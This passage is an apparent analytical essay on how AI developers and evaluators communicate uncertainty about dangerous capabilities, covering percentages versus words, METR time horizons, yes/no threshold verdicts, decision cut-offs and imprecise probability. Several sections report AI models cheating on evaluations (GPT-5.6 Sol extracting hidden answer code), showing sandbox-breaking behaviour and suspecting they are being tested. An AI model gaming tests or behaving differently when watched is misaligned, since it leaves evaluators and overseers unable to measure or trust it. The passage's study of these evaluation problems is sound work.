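The officials' percentages were less accurate than their words mainly because of overconfidence. Their percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, while the words they chose corresponded to probabilities only 19 points away. The weakest assessors accounted for most of the loss of accuracy, and among the better half of participants, percentages and words did not differ significantly in accuracy.

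The study provides no evidence that percentages made readers rash, but it suggests that asking for percentages makes some assessors overconfident. Developers can address this overconfidence by choosing and training assessors carefully. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

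### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, American officials had to estimate the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on several accounts of the debate to report their estimates. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most people seemed to favour about 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%. President Obama complained that he was hearing "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid, he described it on television as "a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

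Obama could hear his advisers disagreeing and knew that their figures were judgments, so he did not make the mistake that critics of stated probabilities fear. But he found the figures little use, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think he underused the information. They argue that if the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% were equally credible, he should have averaged them to get 69%. The lowest estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to question the evidence, but by settling on 50/50 he in effect gave it more. They also think a spread of figures encourages two common habits: shading estimates towards caution and falling back on fifty-fifty when a question is complicated.

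Friedman and Zeckhauser also blame the advisers for mixing up likelihood and confidence. The Director of National Intelligence, for example, called the estimates percentages "of confidence". A listener who hears "60%" may not know whether the adviser thinks bin Laden is slightly more likely than not to be there or has moderate trust in the evidence. They recommend that advisers agree on one probability and state separately how far new information might move it.

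The economist John Kay rejects their account of Obama's conclusion. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay argues that the president's later comments show he was not estimating the odds at 50/50. On Kay's reading, Obama had to make a decision without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If so, comparing his 50% with the average of 69% makes no sense, because only the 69% expresses a degree of belief.

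The raid proved that bin Laden was in the compound, but it can't settle the argument, since that outcome was quite possible at either 50% or 69%. The average also depends on which estimates are used. It falls to 66% if the lowest estimate was 30% rather than 40%, and rises to 78% if the Red Team's estimate is left out. If the president had heard only "69%", he would have been less confused, but he might not have known how widely his advisers disagreed.

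### Three measurements of one model

People can also misread measured figures. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it had caught cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

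| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates, although it looks much more informative. It accounts for chance variation in the results under one scoring rule, but not for uncertainty about which rule is right.

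METR wrote that it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Journalists could easily have turned the figures into a simple score. Four accounts are Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

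| Account | Time horizons given | METR's warning included | Ranks Sol by time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buntz | all three | yes | no |
| The Decoder | 11.3 and over 270 hours | yes | yes, below Claude Mythos |
| Transformer | 11.3 and over 270 hours | yes | yes, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos |
| eWeek | all three | yes | no |

All four included the warning, contrary to what critics would expect. But two of them then used the 11.3 hours to compare Sol with other models. The Decoder did so under the heading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads", although Mythos, at 16 hours or more, leads only if cheating counts as failure. Transformer called Sol's result "roughly on par" with that of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and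 that visitors to METR's page had to hover over the model's dot to see it.

These four accounts are weak evidence about how most people quote such figures. All appeared in technology or trade publications, and all were reporting the cheating that made the figures unreliable. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the careful qualifications in its technical paper on time horizons, and that social media then amplified the stronger claims. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that many people took the same study as proof that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, which the study did not show.

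Defenders of stated probabilities can point out that people also misread time horizons, and nobody proposes to abolish them for that reason. Critics can reply that a misread measurement is easier to correct. Another evaluator could run Sol on the same tasks, apply all three scoring rules and see where the difference comes from. Repeating an assessment by seven experts would show how much their answers vary, but not which answer was right.

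### Labels, rounding and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to label the figure as a judgment in the same phrase as the number, as in "seven assessors judge it about 30% likely", because people who quote the number may leave out a footnote. The developer can also keep credences out of tables of test results. METR similarly explains its measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it answers "No" to the question of whether a 2-hour time horizon means that an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours.

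In the experiment on national security officials, both groups in the hostage scenario read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. The results therefore show how people react to percentages that already have such a label, but not whether the label works. Readers who find an unlabelled 30% in a table of benchmark scores might react less cautiously.

Rounding has better support, because the experiments on distances and prices tested almost exactly this change. *Confidence confusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the drawback. Someone whose best estimate is 31.5% must either report it and seem too sure, or say 30% and misstate her estimate. The loss of accuracy is usually tiny. If 31.5% is the right probability, reporting 30% raises the expected Brier score from 0.2158 to 0.2160, where lower is better. Rounding matters more for very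 small probabilities, because 0.4% becomes zero, and near a trigger such as 10%, because 9.6% rounds up to it. In those cases the developer should apply its rule to the unrounded figure and say so. Rounding also leaves the original objection in place, since readers can mistake "30%" for a measurement as easily as "31.5%".

A developer can also publish the inputs beside the result. It would write that the assessors started at 20%, thought the tests had a 30% chance of missing a real capability, and arrived at 7%. A reader who trusts the tests less can substitute 50% for the 30% and get 11%. METR did something similar when it published all three time horizons for Sol, and two of the four accounts repeated all three. But the inputs to a credence are also judgments, so a reader who mistakes the 7% for a measurement may mistake the 20% and 30% for measurements too. None of these experiments tested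 whether readers understand a credence better when they can see its inputs.

The last remedy follows Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to say what would change the figure. An assessor at 30% might add that a laboratory trial will finish in March, with a 25% chance of a result that would raise her credence to 75% and a 75% chance of one that would lower it to 15%. Weighted by their chances, these credences average 30%, as they should. If she had said that the second result would leave her at 30%, the average would be 41%, and she would have to explain why she wasn't already at 41%.

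A statement like this is hard to confuse with a test score, and it shows the developer what there is to gain by waiting for the trial. If no further evidence is coming, the developer has less reason to wait, however unsure the assessor is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals on a related idea, separating the probability of a judgment from the confidence behind it. Those experiments concerned political decisions, so they don't show how an executive or regulator would respond to such a statement about an AI model.

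## The reply that yes/no verdicts hide the same uncertainty

A developer worried that readers will mistake a credence for a measurement could publish only a yes/no verdict, as companies usually do. Defenders of stated probabilities reply that a verdict doesn't remove the uncertainty. A developer that says a threshold hasn't been crossed has judged its evidence good enough, which means accepting some chance of being wrong. In effect, it has compared a credence with a cut-off without publishing either.

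### The cut-off behind a verdict

A developer deciding whether to apply stronger safeguards can make two mistakes. It can apply them to a harmless model, which wastes effort and blocks legitimate users, at a cost c. Or it can leave them off a dangerous model and allow harm that they would have prevented, at a cost L. (Strictly, L is that harm minus what the safeguards would have cost.)

If p is the credence that the model has the dangerous capability, applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because they are needless with probability 1 − p. Leaving them off has an expected cost of pL. The developer should therefore apply them when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

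p > c / (c + L).

If missing a capability is 19 times as bad as imposing needless safeguards, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. The cut-off is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

In the earlier example, two of the assessors who read the same failed tests reached credences of 2.4% and 33%. Both think the model probably lacks the capability, so both could sign a verdict of "not crossed". But suppose c is $1 million and L is $19 million. At 2.4%, the expected cost is $0.46 million without the safeguards and $0.98 million with them, so the developer should leave them off. At 33%, the expected costs are $6.3 million and $0.67 million, so the developer should apply them.

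The formula also works backwards, from a decision to the relative harms it implies. A developer that leaves the safeguards off at a credence of 33% is acting as if a missed capability is at most twice as bad as needless safeguards. At 2.4%, leaving them off makes sense even if a missed capability is up to 40 times as bad.

The developer bears most of c, while other people suffer most of L. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, it will treat an L of 19c as 1.9c, and its cut-off will rise from 5% to 34%. It would then leave the safeguards off at a probability of 33%, and nobody could learn this from a verdict of "not crossed".

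A critic of stated probabilities can accept all this and still prefer verdicts, because a verdict commits the developer only to the claim that the probability is on one side of the cut-off. Someone can be sure that a suitcase weighs less than 50 kg without knowing whether it weighs 15 or 20. This is a good answer when every reasonable reading of the evidence puts the credence far from the cut-off. It doesn't help with borderline models, because an assessor who can't choose between 2.4% and 33% can't say whether the probability is above or below 5%.

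A developer might also reach its verdict by a fixed rule, such as "not crossed if the model fails all 299 attempts", without estimating a probability. But whoever wrote the rule already had to judge how many dangerous models it would let through.

The reply shows that yes/no verdicts depend on the same poorly grounded judgment as credences, but it doesn't provide better grounds for either.

### Company verdicts in 2025 and 2026

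Anthropic and OpenAI have both hedged their verdicts on borderline models, and what they did has not always followed from the verdict.

| Date | Model and capability | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, known biological weapons | Could not rule out | Applied the stricter safeguards |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed | Restricted biology research in the public version |
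| 7 August 2026 | Astra, Critical cyber capability | Could not rule out | Tightened controls and paused some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, Critical cyber capability | Crossed | Limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed | Kept blocking most biology research in the public version |

Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold, so it released the model with safeguards designed for models above it. In its February 2026 post describing the "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic said it had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but its own uncertainty made its case weak. A published credence of 30% that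 the model was above the threshold might not have persuaded them either, but they could have compared it with their own cut-offs.

Four months later, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Its strongest evidence that the model could do so came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

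That result is suggestive, but six teams is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. All six teams also used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

On the other side, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new, and that it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also had no laboratory results to show whether the model's biological designs would work. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

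Anthropic gave the same verdict on novel weapons for three later models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by an outside group, observes that the September verdict on that model depended mostly on its poor strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance in exercises with people. Three weeks later, Anthropic cleared Opus 5.5 partly because it had not improved on several of those weaknesses. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but asked "what kind of higher number" would have put it above.

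Readers can't tell from four identical verdicts whether Anthropic became more or less sure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. That suspicion could raise the probability that a test misses a dangerous capability, so Anthropic had reason to change its confidence.

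Mowshowitz disputes another November verdict, that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. He points to METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, whose 95% interval included 2. Taken at face value, that estimate implies a roughly 40% probability of a doubling. There are reasons to go lower, since the estimate concerned a more advanced internal model and METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Still, a reader who saw only "not crossed" would be unlikely to guess that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

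OpenAI's statements about Astra became firmer within a month. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. It isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, and two days later its *Safety overview* (2026) simply stated that the model did.

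By September, OpenAI had direct demonstrations of what Astra could do. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

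One of the two ways to meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI still had to decide whether successes against a few systems were enough. But these successes were much stronger evidence for a verdict of "crossed" than any number of failures could have been for "not crossed".

A company can also publish its results and its verdict without the reasoning that connects them, a common complaint about reports in 2025. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but placed it below the threshold without explaining which results would have put it above. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after publishing scores on six multiple-choice biology tests, with no human scores for comparison. A credence would not have fixed this, because "10%" without reasons is as hard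 to check as "not crossed". Anthropic did better with Mythos 5, listing its best evidence on each side and the weaknesses it considered most disqualifying.

### What forecasts lose when rounded

Where outcomes are known, researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost by replacing probabilities with coarse categories. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 participants gave percentages for 380 yes/no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

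The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. With two bands, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25%, and every forecast above it became 75%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the increase in error on the median question.

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official bands |
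|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

The two bands correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that a claim is more likely true than not. The three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven official bands correspond to the likelihood words that American intelligence analysts use. Most of the loss comes from having only two or three bands, and seven are nearly as good as percentages for most people.

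Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their original forecasts were more accurate. If events that a forecaster calls 95% likely do happen 95% of the time, her expected Brier score on them is 0.0475. Rounding her forecasts to 75% raises it to 0.0875, an 84% increase in error.

The study supports stating probabilities, but not very finely. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That is enough to separate "about a third" from "about a half", but not 37.2% from 35%.

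The two-band result doesn't apply directly to a verdict, which may have a cut-off well below 50%. A verdict at the right cut-off is as useful as a probability for the decision it was made for, because a developer with a 5% cut-off acts the same way at 1% and at 4%. But a regulator who would demand safeguards above 2% can't tell from that developer's "not crossed" verdict whether to intervene. The Brier score accounts for readers with different cut-offs, since it is proportional to the average loss of decision makers whose cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

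Friedman and colleagues give several reasons for caution about applying their result elsewhere. The forecasters were volunteers, and they made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Every question concerned the future, whereas a capability claim concerns a model that already exists. The researchers expected judgments about the present to be easier, but had no data on this. They also rounded the percentages afterwards instead of asking some forecasters to answer in words. Friedman's experiment with national security officials did compare the two formats, and those who gave percentages were less accurate than those who chose words.

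Capability claims also differ from the tournament's questions, which were precise enough for judges to record an outcome and gave forecasters a steady supply of results to learn from. An assessor of biological capability has vaguer thresholds and gets very little feedback, so she may be closer to the untrained forecasters, who lost about a tenth with two bands, than to the superforecasters. The study shows that people can use fine distinctions under good conditions, but not that assessors of dangerous capabilities can.

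### What verdicts do better

Defenders of yes/no verdicts can point out that a developer eventually has to either release the model or hold it back, and a credence of 12% doesn't determine which.

However, safeguards have become less all-or-nothing. Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Fable for the public and as Mythos for approved users. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic can also adjust how much Fable blocks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. If blocked requests were the only harm from needless safeguards, that change would cut c by 40% and lower a cut-off of 5% to about 3%. As needless safeguards do less harm, a developer should apply safeguards on weaker evidence.

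A stronger argument for verdicts is that a fixed trigger can commit a company to act before it knows what that will require. Anthropic hoped its policy would be an internal "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It believes this partly worked, because it developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet its own standard. This is the company's own assessment, but the mechanism is plausible. A manager can keep arguing about whether 12% is high, but arguing is harder once the company has promised to act on a verdict of "crossed".

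A trigger binds a company only as long as the company keeps its wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and had said in April that it had always had a larger increase in mind. Even so, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as able to "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, which closely resembles the old wording. Anthropic has also loosened some of its promises. The safety plans it now publishes contain goals on which it will grade itself, rather than "hard commitments".

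A wrong verdict should be easier to identify than a wrong credence. If a developer clears a model and an amateur then uses it to build a weapon, the verdict was wrong, but a credence of 7% could still be defended. However, outsiders can check a verdict only if they know what it means, and Anterola and colleagues argue that companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify that a model has crossed one.

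A wrong verdict also doesn't prove that the developer judged badly. If a well-calibrated developer gives each of many models a 4% chance of having a dangerous capability, about one in 25 will have it. With a 5% cut-off for safeguards, the developer will correctly apply none to these models, and its "no" verdict will still be wrong for about one in 25. A reviewer needs to know the probability behind each verdict to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

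Finally, a bare probability can become an excuse for delay. An executive who hears "30%" may order another round of tests, and in the experiment with officials, percentages generally made people more inclined to wait. A verdict of "crossed" makes delay harder to justify. The problem is mainly the lack of a cut-off, since a company that had promised to act at 5% would have no reason to wait at 30%.

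### "Cannot rule out" as a third verdict

A company that says it cannot rule out a capability avoids claiming more than it knows. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the phrase to mean that the evidence of safety was too weak to justify leaving the safeguards off, so "cannot rule out" is a middle verdict between two cut-offs. A developer might say "ruled out" below a probability of 5%, "crossed" above 90% and "cannot rule out" in between.

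Allowing a verdict other than "crossed" or "not crossed" lets a developer act while it is still uncertain. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it was ready to say that the model had crossed the threshold. With only those two verdicts, it would have had to overstate its evidence in August or continue under the old controls.

But the middle verdict covers too wide a range. In the example, models at 6% and 89% get the same label. A company can also keep giving that verdict indefinitely. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It treated the model as having that capability, as it had treated many earlier ones. If a company repeats "cannot rule out" often enough, readers can no longer infer from it that anything has changed.

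The phrase also changes the burden of proof. For known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as above the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For novel weapons, it placed the model near the border and gave a verdict of "not crossed". Under the first standard, a model that near the border could hardly have been judged below it. A developer that asks whether it can rule a capability out is using a low probability cut-off, while one that asks whether the model has the capability may be using a cut-off near 50%.

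The difference may be justified. Safeguards against novel weapons can block advanced biology research, so c is higher. Anthropic restricted such research in the public version of Mythos 5 despite its verdict. But it kept its existing security against model theft, even though it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the biological capabilities without safeguards. Without a published cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic considered that chance acceptable or stronger security too expensive.

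### Warning levels below the threshold

A LessWrong post from June 2026, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, takes the verdict on Mythos 5 as evidence that the final thresholds are in the wrong place to guide action. It first argues that the burden of proof is unequal. A company can show that a model has not crossed the threshold for novel weapons by pointing to one step where the model is weak or the evidence is missing, but showing that it has crossed requires evidence about the whole process from design to use, which the company can't ethically test. The post concludes that even an honest company will tend towards a verdict of "not crossed".

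Suppose a weapon requires eight steps, and an assessor is 90% sure that the model can give enough help with each one. If the steps are independent, she should be about 43% sure that it can give enough help with all eight. Asked whether the threshold has more likely been crossed or not, she would answer "not crossed", despite strong evidence about every step. If the cut-off for safeguards were 5% instead, her 43% would trigger them. Part of the bias therefore comes from basing the verdict on which answer is more likely, and a lower cut-off would remove that part.

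The post proposes keeping the final thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each warning level would cover one bottleneck in making a weapon, and the trigger would be something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much they have to correct it. The company would choose the levels and its responses in advance. A partial result would then count in favour of stronger safeguards, rather than as proof that something was still missing.

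Versions of this idea already exist. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, includes "pre-hazard" thresholds and an early warning protocol. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies, also describes early warning tests with alert thresholds set in advance.

The post doesn't propose specific levels, and Anthropic's results show why they would be hard to choose. With Mythos 5, teams did an estimated 72.5 days' work in 16 hours. With the more capable Mythos 5.2, in an exercise with different tasks, graders estimated 15 days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 would have triggered a 30-day warning level in June, but the stronger Mythos 5.2 would not have triggered it in November. A company would have to tie each level to a particular exercise and keep it unchanged for as long as it remained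 informative.

Warning levels would let a company act without stating a probability, because the trigger is a measurement. Someone would still have to decide that 30 days' work in 16 hours is worrying and 15 days' work is not, with no more data on what either means for an attacker. If the levels are too low, harmless models will trigger them, and staff may learn to ignore them. The advantage is that the company makes this judgment once, in public, before a valuable model depends on it.

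### Publishing the verdict, the credence and the cut-off

A developer could publish its probability estimate, its cut-off and its decision. It might write: "Our assessors think it about 12% likely that the model has crossed the threshold. We apply the stronger safeguards above 5%, so we are applying them." Others can hold the developer to this clear decision, and readers with a different cut-off can use the 12% to make their own.

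Giving a probability instead of a yes/no verdict also separates two kinds of judgment. Virologists may know better than most people how likely a model is to help an attacker, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept for better software. Experts could estimate the probability, and a regulator could set the cut-off. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes something similar, in which an outside agency's AI forecasters would read companies' code and research notes and estimate the chance of dangerous events, and regulators would act on those estimates. But the forecasts would concern events such as a biological disaster, and there is even less evidence to base those probabilities on than there is for probabilities about a model's capabilities.

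Critics can object that the cut-off is another number without a firm basis, since it depends on L, which nobody knows well. If a missed capability could be 10 to 1,000 times as bad as needless safeguards, the cut-off could be anywhere from 9% to 0.1%. But many decisions don't depend on the exact cut-off. At a credence of 33%, the developer should apply the safeguards under every cut-off in that range. At 2.4%, it would have to decide how bad a missed capability would be, and a yes/no verdict alone lets it avoid explaining that decision.

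The developer can reduce its incentive to nudge a credence below a cut-off by using several cut-offs, such as extra monitoring above 1%, restricted access above 5% and no release above 30%. Lowering a credence from 5.2% to 4.8% would then avoid only the access restrictions. Companies may have a simpler reason to refuse to give probabilities, since a developer with a 5% cut-off is admitting that it would release a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous. A developer that reports only "not crossed" may be accepting the same risk without giving a figure that others can quote.

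A critic who thinks the evidence can't support 12% or any other single figure might still accept an upper limit. The developer could publish its verdict and cut-off and say only that it judges the probability to be below 5%. This claims less than a point estimate, and it is enough for any reader whose own cut-off is 5% or higher. A reader who would act at 1% would still need to know how far below 5% the developer thinks the probability is.

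## Ranges, and separate figures for evidence and ignorance

A developer that can't defend a single credence but wants to say more than "below 5%" can publish a lower and an upper figure. The main advantage of a range is that it claims less than a single number. But writers use ranges for at least three different things, and a reader who confuses them may misjudge both the model and what would settle the question.

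### Three things a range can mean

Suppose a fictional model has failed all 60 attempts to break into a simulated network. The developer could publish any of these ranges.

| Range | What it covers | How someone produces it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.9% | The model's success rate on the test | Counts the attempts and applies a formula | More attempts |
| 5% to 70% | The experts' credences that the model has crossed the threshold | Asks ten experts and reports the lowest and highest answers | Agreement among the experts |
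| 2.4% to 33% | The credences that the evidence permits | Repeats the calculation with every reasonable prior and miss probability | Evidence about the prior or the miss probability |

Someone who doubts the tests could accept the sampling interval in the top row and still put the probability of danger at 33%. A reader who mistakes that interval for a range of credences will think the developer has put the probability below 5%.

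The spread of experts' estimates can be much narrower or wider than the evidence justifies. Five virologists who trained in the same laboratory might all answer between 8% and 12%, even though 2% or 30% would fit the evidence equally well. Asking more people can't narrow the range between the lowest and highest answers, since each new answer either falls within it or widens it. Discussion can narrow it even if nobody learns anything about the model.

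The set of permitted credences, from 2.4% to 33%, describes reasonable degrees of belief about a yes-or-no question. It does not contain a true value that more testing would find. People used to sampling intervals may also misread it as containing such a value, probably near the middle.

Even when correctly labelled, a range of credences from 2.4% to 33% can mean either that four assessors hold different firm credences or that one assessor can't settle on a figure within the range. The four may reach agreement by comparing their reasons, but the lone assessor needs better evidence.

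### Belief as a set of probabilities

The theory behind permitted credences is called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes its standard model, in which a set of probability functions represents one person's beliefs. One can picture the set as a committee in her head, where each member has a definite credence in every claim. When she learns something, each member updates by the ordinary rules of probability. In the example of the failed tests, each pair of a prior and a miss probability is one committee member, and the members' credences end up between 2.4% and 33%.

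The philosopher James Joyce argues for such sets by distinguishing the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads about a 50% chance on the next toss. Someone who knows nothing about a coin, not even whether it is fair, may also say 50%, because she has no reason to favour either side. The single number hides the difference between their evidence. On Joyce's view, the second person should have a range of credences, perhaps from 0 to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley likewise considers lack of information the most important reason for imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Mark Kaplan accuses those who insist on a single number of "advocating false precision".

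Defenders of single numbers reply that the two people differ in how they would respond to new evidence. One more head would barely change the first person's credence but could change the second's considerably. An assessor could follow Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice and state how far new information might move her credence. This conveys much of the difference. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, as many people do.

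The width of a range is also an unreliable guide to how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, a range that allows for both accounts will be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A developer might report a wide range because it has run no laboratory trials, or because it has run two large ones with opposite results.

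A range that is too cautious can even make learning impossible. If an assessor allows every prior from 0 to 100%, her credences after the failed tests will still run from 0 to 100%, however good the tests were. The committee members who began at 0 or 100% can't change their minds, and for every credence in between, some member ends up holding it. Excluding the extremes helps. With priors from 1% to 99% and a miss probability of 0.1, her credences after the failed tests run from 0.1% to 91%. With a miss probability of 0.01, the upper end falls to 50%. Walley accepts that total ignorance is useless as a starting point in practice, but that starting close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

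### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges of credence concerns how to act on them. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who is offered two bets on a claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that she will be offered B immediately after A. Taking both guarantees her $5, so Elga argues that refusing both would be irrational.

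Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%, so anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of them. But suppose her credence is the range from 10% to 80%. Each bet is attractive at some credences in that range and unattractive at others, so it seems natural to say that she may refuse A, and then that she may refuse B.

A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose permanent safeguards are worth installing if the probability of a dangerous capability is above 5%, and a temporary ban on biology questions is worth lifting if it is below 10%. With a range from 2.4% to 33%, the developer could cite the lower end to refuse the safeguards and the upper end to keep the ban. No single probability justifies both decisions, because refusing the safeguards requires a probability of 5% or less and keeping the ban requires one of 10% or more.

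One solution is to bet according to the midpoint, which is 45% for a range from 10% to 80%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of 45%, it is also too vague to justify a maximum price of exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. He concludes that perfectly rational people have single credences.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, later conceded that his argument does not rule out another rule, under which people choose the option with the best expected value in the worst case, meaning at whichever credence in their range is least favourable to that option. The person offered the bets can foresee that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because at a credence of 10% B loses an average of $7.50. If she takes A, she will then take B, because B turns a risky position into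 a certain gain of $5. So she takes both. But this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be a problem for a developer deciding whether to run another test.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's demand. They argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The encyclopedia article adds that a range could correctly describe what someone believes even if nobody had found a good rule for acting on it.

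Elga's argument also allows a developer to publish a range. The argument is about what an ideally rational person believes, while a published range shows other people how much the evidence has settled. A developer could act on a credence of 12% and still report that reasonable assumptions give anything from 2.4% to 33%. Using 12% for every decision would also prevent it from making the pair of refusals described above.

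### What a range does to a decision

If the developer's cut-off for stronger safeguards is 5%, a range from 2.4% to 33% doesn't settle the decision, because the cut-off falls inside it. The same range would settle it if the cut-off were 1%, because the whole range is higher, or 50%, because the whole range is lower. Unlike a single figure, a range therefore shows whether an uncertainty matters to a particular decision.

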